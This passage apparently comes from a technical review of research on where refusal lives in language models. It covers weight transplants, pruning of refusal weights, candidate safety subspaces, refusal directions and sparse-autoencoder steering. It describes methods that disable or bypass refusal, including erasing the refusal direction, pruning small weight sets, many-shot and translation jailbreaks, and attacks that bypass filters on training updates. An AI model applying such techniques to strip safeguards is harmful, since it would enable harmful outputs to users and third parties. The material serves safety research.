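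In Zong and colleagues' largest test, with 100 such requests and a pair of models based on Alibaba's Qwen2, copying all the MLP weights produced 61 refusals, while copying all the attention weights produced 8. In smaller tests on this pair and on a pair based on Llama 3.1 8B, copying the MLP weights produced at least 2.7 times as many refusals as copying the attention weights. They conclude that refusal depends mainly on the MLP weights.

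In the Qwen2 models, the MLP blocks contain nearly seven times as many weights as the attention blocks, so a result of 61 to 8 does not show that an individual MLP weight matters much more to refusal than an individual attention weight. The two transfers together account for at most 69 of the 100 requests. The model refused at least 31 only when it had more of the safety-trained weights than either transfer supplied.

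To find where refusal is located, the team copied the MLP weights of four layers at a time. Layers 8 to 11, somewhat below the middle of the network, worked best. A search that added one group of layers at a time also chose these layers first in all six combinations of model pair and test set. The evidence is weaker in one combination, where no group produced a refusal by itself and the search had to break the tie by counting other safe answers. In the test with 100 requests, layers 8 to 11 produced 13 refusals and the next best group produced 11. Refusal is somewhat concentrated in these layers, but most of it depends on other layers as well.

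The contributions of layers to refusal are not additive. In the Qwen2 pair, six of the seven groups produced 64 refusals, and adding the seventh reduced the count to 61. Assigning each layer a fixed percentage of the refusal behaviour therefore makes little sense.

The model with all the MLP weights also mistakenly refused 33 of 100 harmless requests chosen to test for such mistakes, while the model with the attention weights refused 2. Zong and colleagues did not measure general ability, so their experiment helps locate refusal but does not show what else the same weights do.

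Pruning gives a sharper location. Orgad and colleagues took the refusal weights identified by the method of Wei and colleagues, and pruned only those within a run of consecutive layers. In each of three models, they found a run of five to seven layers that was enough to reproduce the effect of pruning refusal weights throughout the network:

| Model | Layers in the model | Layers in the run | Share of the model | Depth |
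|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 5 | 16% | From about a third to halfway |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 6 | 12% | Just past halfway |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 64 | 7 | 11% | From just over 60% to just under 75% |

They compare refusal to a gate that most requests have to pass through. Their search does not rule out that another run of layers would work. The gate is also only part of the mechanism, because many layers process a request before it reaches the gate, and later layers still have to produce the refusal.

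*Tripwire* (2026), which used another method to select safety neurons, also places them in the middle and upper layers of Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, with almost none in the early layers. But the safety neurons that Zhao and colleagues identified don't fit this pattern well. Disabling those in the first 10 layers of Llama 2 and Mistral, or the first 16 of Llama 3, almost completely broke refusal. When the team worked backwards from the last layer, they had to disable nearly all the safety neurons before refusal broke down. They also found 77% of Llama 2's safety neurons in the attention blocks, although these contain fewer than half as many weights as the MLP blocks.

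The choice of method can explain much of this. Zhao and colleagues' definition covers any neuron that strongly affects the processing of every harmful request. That should favour neurons that help the model read the request, and they link the large share of these neurons in attention blocks to understanding it. Zong and colleagues took weights that safety training had changed and copied them into another model. A model could use weights from pre-training to read a request and weights that safety training altered later to trigger the refusal. Refusal would then need both, but a transplant between two models that can both read requests would mostly reveal the weights that safety training altered.

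### Why there is no single list of refusal weights

Two methods can select different weights even when the model and the aim are the same. For example, Orgad and colleagues pruned two lists of refusal weights. The longer list, made with the method of Wei and colleagues, contains the weights that contribute most to refusals. The much shorter list contains the weights that most strongly suppress harmful answers.

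| Model | Weights pruned | Harmful requests refused | Trivia accuracy | Accuracy on six multiple-choice tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 85% | 68% | 63% |
| | Longer list | 11% | 63% | 61% |
| | Shorter list | 6% | 67% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | None | 100% | 69% | 66% |
| | Longer list | 19% | 64% | 64% |
| | Shorter list | 4% | 69% | 67% |

Pruning the weights on either list stopped most refusals, and the pruned models gave usable harmful answers, so they had not simply broken down. Pruning the longer list lowered trivia accuracy by about five points, and pruning the shorter list lowered it by at most one. By these measures refusal is highly separable from general ability, although the pruning did make the models worse at judging and explaining harm.

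In Llama 3.1 8B, the two lists overlapped by 0.02%. This is possible because refusing takes several steps, and a model that fails at any one of them will not refuse. One list might contain weights that help the model recognise harm, and the other weights that help it begin a refusal. Pruning either list would stop the refusals, so both would contain weights that refusal needs, even with none in common. Since refusal needs every step, it makes no sense to single out one as responsible for it.

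That one list is much longer than the other supports the same conclusion. Pruning the weights on the shorter list made refusal collapse, even with nearly all the weights on the longer list left in place. Ranking weights by importance and applying a cut-off therefore does not show which weights someone would have to remove.

One gap in this argument is that the same weights might cause the effect in both cases. About half of the weights on the shorter list may also be on the longer one, despite the tiny overlap figure. To rule out this explanation, one would have to prune the shared weights separately.

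The audit of selection methods by Eswar and colleagues avoids this problem because the two sets of rows it compared were equally large. Two methods selected largely different rows, and editing either set made models refuse more. The team found the rows by comparing how strongly a model leaned towards refusing a harmful request and a closely matched harmless one. The edited models still answered most harmless requests. One method worked better on Llama models and the other on Qwen models.

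Eswar and colleagues call refusal redundant because many different sets of rows can produce it. This does not mean that other weights keep a model refusing after some are removed, since the models that Orgad and colleagues pruned mostly stopped refusing. The audit shows that one can push a model towards refusing at many different points, but it doesn't identify which weights refusal needs.

Which weights are identified as responsible for refusal also depends on the requests used to find them. Li and colleagues found different weights with different collections of harmful requests, and Zhao and colleagues found different neurons with different languages. Across English, Italian, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese, typically less than 30% of the safety neurons for one language were also safety neurons for another. Neurons that seem responsible for refusal in English may therefore contribute much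 less to refusal in Thai.

Figures such as 3% of weights, 0.5% of neurons or 1.3% of units therefore measure different things. Each is the size of a set, identified by one method, that was enough to disrupt refusal in particular models on particular requests, with a loss of general ability that the researchers considered acceptable. A better search may find a smaller set, as the shorter list of Orgad and colleagues shows. Defences that freeze a chosen set of safety weights also face a difficulty, because an attacker may be able to stop the refusals by changing other weights.

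## Why do studies of directions and subspaces find safety entangled with ability?

In pruning experiments, researchers have found a small set of weights that refusal depends on but general ability mostly does not. Researchers who study directions instead of single weights often conclude the opposite. Ponkshe and colleagues found no subspace specific to safety, and another team damaged a model's general ability by strengthening its refusals. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers change different things and define general ability differently.

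### Projecting new training onto a candidate safety subspace

Fine-tuning a chat model often makes it less safe, even when the new material is harmless. Several proposed defences assume that safety has its own subspace in the model's weights. A developer could then remove the part of each update that falls inside this subspace and keep the rest. Ponkshe and colleagues tested this assumption on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 1B and three sizes of Qwen2.5.

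To build a candidate subspace, they subtract the weights of the base model from those of the finished chat model:

Δ_A = W_A − W_0.

This difference contains everything that post-training changed, including the ability to follow instructions. They therefore made a second difference, Δ_S, by fine-tuning base models only on safe answers. For each matrix in a difference, singular value decomposition ranks the directions of change, and the top k directions form the candidate safety subspace. If U_k has these directions as its columns, the projection P_k = U_k U_kᵀ splits any later update Δ into a part inside the subspace and a part outside it:

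Δ = P_k Δ + (I − P_k) Δ.

The team could then add only one part to the chat model and test the result. If the subspace were specific to safety, most of the effect of harmful training should come from the part inside the subspace, and most of the effect of useful training from the part outside it.

In their first experiment, they fine-tuned each chat model on either 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful answers, and kept only the inside part of the update. They measured utility as accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. To measure harmfulness, they had another model grade answers to harmful requests from 1 (least harmful) to 5. The table shows the results of keeping a quarter of the directions in the alignment difference, either the top quarter or a random quarter.

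| Model | Maths: before | Maths: full update | Maths: top quarter | Maths: random quarter | Harm: before | Harm: full update | Harm: top quarter | Harm: random quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 2.80 | 4.07 | 3.29 | 3.11 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 1.74 | 3.41 | 2.34 | 1.91 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 1.55 | 2.09 | 1.80 | 1.66 |
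| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 1.47 | 2.16 | 1.71 | 1.55 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 1.30 | 2.12 | 1.56 | 1.44 |

The top directions did not hold a larger share of either update than random directions did, measured by squared size. But their share usually had more effect, on mathematics as well as on harm. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that a change along these directions has a large effect whatever the model is learning.

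The two effects are not always equal, though. In Llama 2, the top quarter reproduced 36% of the rise in harmfulness and a random quarter 10%, while for mathematics the figures were 40% and 30%. The gap was also larger for harmfulness in the two larger Qwen models, but it was larger for mathematics in Llama 3.2. These differences are too inconsistent across models to support a safety subspace.

The second experiment is closer to what a defender would face. The team trained on a mixture that was one-fifth harmful answers and four-fifths mathematics, then removed the part of the update inside the subspace. They report that utility and harmfulness fell together. Removing the alignment directions cost more mathematics than removing random ones, for about the same reduction in harm. Their table for the mixed data, whose caption describes keeping directions rather than removing them, shows the same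 link between the two scores. These are the figures for Llama 2 7B:

| Share of directions kept | Maths, alignment directions | Maths, random directions | Harm, alignment directions | Harm, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full update | 0.30 | 0.30 | 3.08 | 3.08 |
| 99% | 0.28 | 0.28 | 2.74 | 2.79 |
| 75% | 0.27 | 0.28 | 2.38 | 2.38 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.26 | 2.15 | 2.09 |
| 25% | 0.23 | 0.23 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
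| 1% | 0.21 | 0.20 | 1.77 | 1.74 |
| No update | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.74 | 1.74 |

With the alignment directions, harmfulness falls somewhat faster than mathematical ability, but random directions give the same advantage. The advantage must therefore come from weakening the update rather than from finding where safety is. With three-quarters of the alignment directions, the model keeps 70% of its gain in mathematics but only 48% of its rise in harmfulness.

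Ponkshe and colleagues also checked that the projected models had not simply become less capable. In the two smaller Qwen models, accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test stayed at about 61–62% and 64–65% in every condition, and the models refused only 3–6% of harmless requests. The projections hardly affected the models' existing knowledge. The utility that rose and fell with harmfulness was newly learned mathematics, whereas pruning studies measure whether a model keeps abilities it already has.

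### Comparing the updates with each other

A safety subspace might exist somewhere other than the top directions of the alignment difference, so in their third experiment Ponkshe and colleagues compared the updates directly, using the overlap measure MSO. If safety had its own subspace, they expected the updates from harmful training and alignment to overlap most, because the two push safety in opposite directions and MSO ignores sign.

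But the updates from harmful training and alignment were not the closest pair in any layer of any model. In the main comparison, the closest pair was useful training and harmful training. In the models trained only on safe answers, the closest pair was useful training and safety training, even though the safe and harmful answers came from the same dataset. The results were similar when the team used preference optimisation to train Llama 3.2 1B for safety. Projecting the updates in only one layer at a time, in ten layers of Qwen2.5 1.5B, didn't separate safety from learning either.

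Part of this pattern may come from how the updates were made. The useful and harmful updates could be similar regardless of their training data, because both started from the same chat model and used the same training settings, while the alignment difference came from a developer's much longer training. The mathematics set was also five times as large as the harmful set, which could affect how closely each update resembles the safety update.

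More basically, harmful training does not have to reverse safety training. Refusal takes several steps, and harmful training could disrupt a step that safety training barely changed. The two updates would then overlap little even if the changes from safety training were confined to a separate subspace. The low overlap is good evidence against a defence that monitors only one subspace, since harmful training can evidently work outside it, but it is weaker evidence that no separate safety subspace exists.

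### One refusal direction or several?

In their fourth experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues examined activations instead of weights. They recorded activations for mathematics problems and for two sets of harmful prompts, then compared the main directions of each. The directions for the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those for the mathematics problems. The researchers take this as evidence that models process safe and unsafe prompts in shared subspaces.

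This seems to contradict a well-known earlier result. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) examined 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. In each it found a refusal direction, the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and on harmless requests. Erasing this direction from the activations made the model stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

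Both findings can hold because harmful and harmless requests can share a subspace and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose harmful requests all have the value +1 along some direction and harmless requests all have −1. Both groups lie along the same direction, so their overlap is 1, yet their values on it separate them perfectly. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that such directions can control refusal in a particular model, but they reject the further claim that these directions form a stable subspace that encodes only safety and survives more training.

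Erasing the refusal direction also does little damage to general ability. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, note that benchmark scores hardly change except on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that test whether models repeat common misconceptions. In their own tests on seven models, erasing the direction lowered the TruthfulQA score by 5.6 points on average. They then searched for other directions that control refusal, penalising any direction whose removal changed the answers to harmless requests. Erasing the directions they found lowered the score by only 3.1 points on average. Nearly half of the 5.6-point loss therefore came from how researchers had chosen the direction, rather than from removing refusal itself.

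*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) supports this reading. It compares an intervention on the refusal direction throughout the network with one limited to a few components and a few vector coordinates. The limited intervention did no more damage than the full one in 10 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Its advantage was largest in Phi-4 Mini, a small Microsoft model, where the full intervention did especially heavy damage. If the damage had come from refusal itself, narrowing the intervention should not have prevented so much of it.

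Wollschläger and colleagues also found that a model has more than one refusal direction. Their search found "cones", which are sets of directions made by adding a few basic directions in any proportions, without subtracting any. Every direction in a cone controls refusal. All the models had cones of up to five dimensions, although the weakest directions controlled refusal less well as the number of dimensions grew. Larger Qwen models supported cones with more dimensions than smaller ones did.

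Finding several refusal directions does not necessarily mean that a model has several refusal mechanisms. Even when two directions were at right angles, erasing one often weakened the other in later layers, because the layers in between mix them. The team therefore looked for directions that could be erased without affecting each other. They found several in each model, each with less influence on refusal than the usual direction. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, erasing four or more of them together had a greater effect than erasing the usual direction, which suggests that they control partly separate processes. However, the team searched for all of them using the same example answers, which they had generated with the usual direction, so the new directions may be less independent than they look.

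In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, ranging from crime and hate speech to incomplete questions and requests that treat the model as human. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. That is well below 1, the cosine of identical directions, but random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a cosine near 0. Some of the similarity may be artificial, since most of the directions were computed using the same set of harmless requests as a baseline.

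When Joad and colleagues added any of the directions to the activations, the model refused more harmful and harmless requests alike. The style of refusal differed, with one direction producing moral objections and another producing reminders that the model is not human. They compare this to a single control knob for refusal, with different directions determining how the model refuses. Their main figures are weak evidence for the comparison because they come from settings at which the model refused almost everything, where even quite different mechanisms would look alike. In Gemma, every direction made the model refuse at least 92% of the requests that deserved refusal and 93% of those that didn't.

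Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, controlled the comparison more tightly by writing 213 groups of four similar requests. In a typical group, one request might ask for the phone number of a person who does not exist, which the model cannot know, and another for the number of a real private person, which it should not give out. The other two requests change these as little as possible to make them ones the model can answer. For each pair, the team measured how the activations shift between the request the model should refuse and the one it can answer.

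Across six models, the shifts for missing knowledge and for safety had a cosine of 0.70 to 0.79 in the layer where they agreed most. A simple classifier trained on safety refusals also recognised knowledge refusals with 80–86% accuracy. One trained on knowledge refusals recognised safety refusals with only 58–63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The two kinds of refusal differed most clearly in the last layers. Son and colleagues suggest that the decision to refuse forms first and the reason for it later.

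Knowing when not to answer is part of general ability, so an intervention on the shared component could make a model both less safe and more likely to invent facts. That might help explain why TruthfulQA scores fall more than scores on other benchmarks, though neither Son and colleagues nor Wollschläger and colleagues tested the connection.

### What amplifying a refusal feature costs

The most striking losses of general ability come from making models refuse more. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, did this to Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few items from a long list. The items are called features, and the hope is that each corresponds to one recognisable concept. The autoencoder in this study had 24,576 features and used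 32 at a time. It writes an activation vector x as

x = Σ_j z_j d_j + b + ε,

where z_j is the strength of feature j, d_j is its direction, b is a constant and ε is what the autoencoder fails to capture. Nearly all the strengths are zero for any given piece of text.

O'Brien and colleagues looked for features that were active while the model refused a request for bomb-making instructions, and picked the one that most reliably increased refusals. They then fixed its strength at a constant c and left everything else alone, which changes the activations to

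x′ = x + (c − z_j) d_j.

The model is therefore pushed along one direction on every input, whether a request for malware or a school mathematics problem.

| Phi-3 Mini | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 65.0% | 82.5% |
| With a safety instruction in the prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 83.5% |
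| Refusal feature fixed at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 60.1% | 70.0% |
| Refusal feature fixed at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 53.8% | 35.6% |

O'Brien and colleagues found that the model got benchmark questions wrong but refused none of them. On MMLU, it had developed a strong preference for option C. They obtained similar results with Llama 3.1 8B, whose MMLU score fell from 68.0% to 59.1%.

O'Brien and colleagues first describe these losses as a sign that refusal is deeply entangled with general ability, but they conclude from a control experiment that the losses reflect a limitation of feature steering in general. When they amplified a feature related to Western philosophy, which has no special connection with safety, benchmark scores fell by as much or more. The model also claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The safety instruction in the table raised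 refusals much less than steering did, but with almost no loss on the benchmarks.

Later work suggests that a better choice of features reduces the loss of general ability. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes a method that uses autoencoder features to help a model resist attempts to trick it into answering. On types of attack new to the method, it balanced safety and utility better than adding a direction to the ordinary activations did. The difference was largest in Llama 3.1 8B, where adding a direction made utility collapse. *REINS* (2026) notes that the refusal signal is spread across layers, so an edit to a single feature is too small to capture it. Pushing one feature hard enough to produce refusals by itself may be an unusually damaging way to strengthen refusal.

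Joad and colleagues used autoencoders to explain why their 11 directions had such similar effects. The categories share a small core of features and differ in a long tail of specialised ones. A direction computed from ordinary activations combines both, so adding it strengthens the core features whatever the category. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) compared steering methods and reached a compatible result. The most important parts of the methods' directions lie in a shared subspace, while the rest differ.

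### Does the entanglement lie in the choice of coordinates?

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* that safety may only look entangled with ability because researchers describe it using ordinary activations instead of cleaner features. A single number in an activation vector often reflects several unrelated concepts, so they argue that directions for safety get mixed up with others. Their method, SAILS, uses an autoencoder to pick out features that differ between safe and unsafe answers, then starts safety training in small add-on matrices from those features' directions.

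They support the method with a theorem. Suppose that safety depends on r separate concepts, whose directions span an r-dimensional subspace. Someone who works with ordinary activations takes the average difference between safe and unsafe answers, which is a single direction. If P is the projection onto that direction and Q the projection onto the true subspace, the squared error is

‖P − Q‖² = 1 + r − 2 = r − 1.

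The error stays at √(r − 1) no matter how much data one collects, but a good enough autoencoder can recover all r directions and bring the error arbitrarily close to zero.

The calculation correctly shows that one direction cannot span a subspace with r dimensions, but it does not show that mixed-up coordinates are the problem. Even if every number in the activation vector stood for exactly one concept, the average difference would still be a single direction and the error would still be √(r − 1). A fairer comparison would let the ordinary method choose r directions too. The theorem also assumes that concepts unrelated to safety do not differ, on average, between safe and unsafe answers, which removes much of the entanglement from the problem.

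The experiments give the view more support. On three models, SAILS produced safe answers to 97–99.6% of test prompts, compared with 86–92% for two standard methods with add-on matrices of about the same size. It did not pay for this in general ability:

| Average score on general ability | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAILS | 0.366 | 0.404 | 0.670 |
| Standard add-on matrices (LoRA) | 0.362 | 0.350 | 0.652 |
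| A variant of them (DoRA) | 0.365 | 0.340 | 0.670 |

Better starting directions can evidently improve safety without further loss of general ability. But DoRA, which uses no autoencoder, preserved general ability equally well in two of the three models, so an autoencoder is not generally necessary for that. The comparison also includes no method that starts from well-chosen directions in ordinary activations, so it can't show whether the safety gain comes from the autoencoder's coordinates or just from a better starting point. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the safety subspace shifts during training. Better coordinates may make the subspace easier to find, but it hasn't been shown that they keep it stable, and Ponkshe and colleagues doubt that it is.

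### How both sets of results can be true

A simplified example with two weights shows how a few weights can serve only refusal even when safety training updates have no separate subspace. Suppose mathematics and refusal both depend on weight a, while only refusal depends on weight b. Safety training changes a by 10 and b by 1. The change in b is then only 1/101 of the update's squared size, so the main direction of safety training lies almost entirely along a. Mathematics training and harmful training also change a, and harmful training happens to disrupt refusal by doing so.

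The three updates point in nearly the same direction, and filtering out that direction removes the mathematics along with the harm. Yet setting *b* to zero stops the refusals and leaves mathematics intact. Both measurements are correct. Sorting weights by the size of their change ranks *a* highest, while searching for weights that only refusal needs finds *b*.

The projections that Ponkshe and colleagues use could miss such weights for another reason. They keep or discard whole directions in a matrix's output, so they can't isolate one entry from the rest of its row. A set of exclusive weights scattered through many rows and columns would not show up as a few directions.

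Wei and colleagues found directions whose removal stopped refusals with little loss of general ability, but they first excluded the main directions for general ability. Ponkshe and colleagues did not subtract the directions of useful training from their candidate subspaces. Subtracting them and then testing whether harmful training still works through what remains would make the comparison between the two approaches much more direct.

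The steering results also depend on whether the experiment removes a feature or amplifies it. Setting c to zero in the formula above removes the feature. If the feature is inactive on a mathematics problem, z_j is already zero and nothing changes. Setting c to 12 greatly changes the model's computation on the same problem. Removing a feature can therefore do little harm to general ability even when amplifying it does a lot, so the harm from amplification is weak evidence about whether refusal could be removed without harming general ability.

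Attackers also need less than defenders do. A defender who filters training updates needs a subspace that contains every way training could weaken refusal, and little else, whereas an attacker needs only one set of weights or one direction that works. Ponkshe and colleagues present evidence against such a subspace, while the pruning experiments suggest that attackers can find what they need.

*LSSF* (2026), which proposes a way to restore safety after fine-tuning, still relies on a low-dimensional safety subspace in the weights. Its proof assumes that the part of an update that suppresses general ability has no effect on safety, a kind of separation that Ponkshe and colleagues dispute. It is also unclear how much of the remaining damage from erasing a refusal direction is unavoidable. Better directions have reduced the loss on TruthfulQA without eliminating it, and a loss of three points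 could reflect either a real dependence between refusal and ability or an imperfect search for the direction.

Researchers also disagree about how many mechanisms the refusal directions represent. Wollschläger and colleagues infer several mechanisms from directions that barely affect each other, while Joad and colleagues see one shared control with variations in style. The two studies used different requests and tests of independence. One way to decide between them would be to erase the shared core of features that Joad and colleagues found and test whether Wollschläger and colleagues' directions still control refusal.

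## Is the ability to produce harmful answers separate from general ability?

Removing refusal from a model is dangerous only if the model can then write a usable harmful answer. Orgad and colleagues looked for the weights behind this ability and found that, in chat models with safety training, zeroing a tiny fraction of the weights removes much of it and leaves most general ability in place. In most of the models without safety training that they tested, the two abilities are harder to separate.

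### The main experiment

The experiment covers three chat models: Llama 3.1 8B and the 14- and 32-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5. These models normally refuse harmful requests, so the team collected harmful answers from copies with refusal disabled. The team used 412 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, to find the weights to prune, and another 100 to choose how much to prune.

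The researchers ranked the weights by importance score for the harmful answers, then excluded those that mattered most for 412 ordinary instructions. This left about 0.0005% to 0.001% of each model's weights to prune, or up to about 80,000 weights in a model with eight billion.

A pruned model that gives no harmful answers may have lost the ability, or it may just refuse more often. The team therefore tried to get past refusal in two ways. In the milder test, they supplied the opening words of an answer and let the model continue. In the harder test, they also disabled refusal beforehand. These are the results of the milder test, where a harmfulness score of 1 means specific, usable help, with the cost to general ability:

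| | Llama 3.1 8B: before | After | Qwen2.5 14B: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers (0–1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Trivia accuracy | 68% | 64% | 69% | 65% |
| Accuracy on six multiple-choice tasks | 63% | 58% | 66% | 62% |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 6.8 | 7.1 | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| Coherence of trivia answers (0–1) | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

The pruned models still write coherently and retain most of their knowledge, but the loss of general ability is not negligible. If guessing would score about 37.5% on the multiple-choice tasks, as in the tests by Wei and colleagues, Llama lost around a fifth of its advantage over guessing. Among the benchmarks, instruction following declined most.

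Pruning had less effect on the harder test, which used 150 requests from HEx-PHI, a different public collection. The unpruned Llama model scored 0.67 and the pruned one 0.35. The smaller pruned Qwen model scored 0.13 and the larger one 0.46. Pruning evidently removed much of the ability to produce harmful answers, but Llama kept about half of it.

The falls were larger on AdvBench, where pruning could lower Llama's score on the harder test by 82.3% and the larger Qwen model's by 90.8%, while trivia accuracy fell by no more than five points. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because they are the best results among several amounts of pruning and were measured on the same collection that supplied the examples for finding the weights.

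Pruning also helped against other known ways of bypassing refusals. When requests were translated into other languages and combined with a manipulative prompt, pruning lowered the harmfulness score by more than 99% in all three models. Against long prompts that show a model many examples of compliance, it lowered scores by more than 92% in the Qwen models but by only 44% in Llama, from 0.425 to 0.239.

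### Is there anything special about these weights?

Random pruning had almost no effect in any of the three models, so pruning the next-ranked weights is the more informative control. In the milder test, this reduced harmful answers about as much as pruning the top-ranked weights did. Once refusal was disabled, however, models that had lost only the next-ranked weights kept substantially more of their ability to produce harmful answers than models that had lost the top-ranked weights. The gap was modest in Llama and large in both Qwen models. In Llama, pruning the next-ranked weights also damaged instruction following more.

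The same method could not isolate factual knowledge in any of the three models, so it does not cleanly separate every ability. But factual knowledge is unusually hard to isolate because almost any detailed answer depends on it. A narrow, harmless skill, such as writing recipes, would be a closer comparison. If pruning could remove that skill just as cleanly, the separation might show only that narrow skills are easier to remove than broad ones, whether or not they are harmful. Orgad and colleagues accept that other separable abilities may exist.

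Pruning weights identified from one category of harmful answers also reduced harmful answers in other categories, which fits with the overlap between the categories' weight rankings. Some of this overlap may reflect the form of the answers rather than their content, since answers to harmful requests are usually much longer than answers to trivia questions. Excluding the weights for ordinary instructions should reduce this problem but may not eliminate it.

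Pruning also reduced harmful answers in all nine non-English languages tested, including Thai, Bengali and Swahili. By contrast, the safety neurons that Zhao and colleagues found mostly differed from one language to another. But the pruning tests in these nine languages did not disable refusal first, so additional refusals may account for part of the reduction.

Some kinds of bad behaviour do not depend on these weights. Pruning them only occasionally reduced emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad advice makes it misbehave more widely.

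### Does safety training create the separation?

Orgad and colleagues repeated the experiment on pretrained models and their chat versions. For each model, they looked for the largest drop in harmful answers that pruning could achieve while reducing utility, measured as trivia accuracy, by at most five percentage points. The table shows the results of the milder test, along with the share of answers that contained a refusal or a warning before and after pruning.

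| Model | Pretrained: fall in harmfulness | Pretrained: refusals and warnings | Chat: fall in harmfulness | Chat: refusals and warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.5% | 19% → 25% | 92.2% | 35% → 59% |
| Mistral 7B | 18.3% | 23% → 13% | 65.5% | 40% → 83% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 70.4% | 50% → 58% | 99.1% | 87% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 93.5% | 48% → 79% | 96.3% | 87% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 93.4% | 40% → 96% | 94.0% | 87% → 88% |

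In Llama, Mistral and Olmo 3, harmful answers were much easier to separate from general ability in the chat version. But refusals and warnings often increased at the same time, so the table does not show how much ability the models lost. For that, one needs the harder test, which the team ran only on chat models:

| Chat model | Fall in harmfulness at a cost of at most 0.05 | At a cost of at most 0.10 |
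|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.3% | 97.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 95.2% | 96.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 90.8% | 91.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 12.2% | 39.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B, after supervised fine-tuning | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B, after preference optimisation | 83.1% | 94.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B, after reinforcement learning | 72.8% | 95.6% |

Mistral's developers trained it to follow instructions but gave it no explicit safety training. Its harmfulness falls by 65.5% in the milder test but by only 12.2% when refusal is disabled, so most of the apparent separation in the milder test came from extra refusals. Llama keeps most of its separation when refusal is disabled. Its harmfulness still falls by 82.3%, well above the 47.5% for pretrained Llama, even though the pretrained model was given only the milder test. This comparison suggests that something in Llama's post-training made harmful answers more separable,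 and the Mistral result suggests that learning to follow instructions is not enough to do this.

Olmo 3 provides better evidence because its published checkpoints are stages of the same model. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused harmful requests, but with refusal disabled, pruning could lower harmfulness by only 38.5%, even when general ability was allowed to fall by 0.10. After preference optimisation, the figure was 94.1%. Reinforcement learning changed this figure little, which Orgad and colleagues link to the lack of further refusal training at that stage.

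One hypothesis is that the separation develops in two stages. Safety training first installs a refusal mechanism, which pruning can strengthen. Further training then concentrates critical parts of the ability to produce harmful answers in a small set of weights. If this is right, safety training changes how the model stores that ability as well as whether it refuses.

However, the Olmo 3 results do not show what caused the separation. Preference optimisation came after supervised fine-tuning, so the cause could be the method, the additional training or the data. Most of the preference data had nothing to do with safety. In the tests by Latif and colleagues, Olmo 3 became slightly less safe during preference tuning, so whatever separated harmful answers from general ability did not make the model better at refusing ordinary harmful requests.

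The last pretrained checkpoint is also hard to fit into a simple two-stage account. Before any post-training, it already showed a 70.4% fall in the milder test, compared with 37.1% for the first pretrained checkpoint. The last checkpoint's refusals and warnings rose only from 50% to 58%. Some of the change therefore seems to have happened during pretraining.

Pretrained Qwen models are the most awkward case because, in the milder test, their ability to produce harmful answers was almost as separable from general ability as in the chat versions. Orgad and colleagues suggest that the pre-training data already contained examples of refusals or similar behaviour. The increase in refusals after pruning supports this, especially in the larger model, where refusals and warnings rose from 40% to 96%. The rates before pruning are weaker evidence, since the pretrained Olmo 3 checkpoints had similar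 rates.

We can't tell from these results whether pretrained Qwen models have a separable ability to produce harmful answers or just a refusal mechanism that pruning strengthens. Running the harder test on these models would help. If their harmfulness still fell by 90%, the separation could not depend on post-training. If it fell by only 12%, as in Mistral, they would fit the two-stage account quite well.

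Orgad and colleagues compared existing models and did not control how developers trained them, so they say that definitive conclusions need a more controlled study. Such a study could start from a single pretrained checkpoint and give several copies the same amount of preference training, varying only whether it includes safety examples. If only the copies trained with safety examples became separable, that would be strong evidence for the proposed cause.

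### Does the separation grow with model size?

In the milder test, Orgad and colleagues compared four Qwen2.5 chat models and found that harmful answers were easier to separate from general ability in larger models. They could not separate the two in the model with 1.5 billion weights. They could in the model with 7 billion, but doing so significantly reduced its utility. The models with 14 and 32 billion weights gave the best results.

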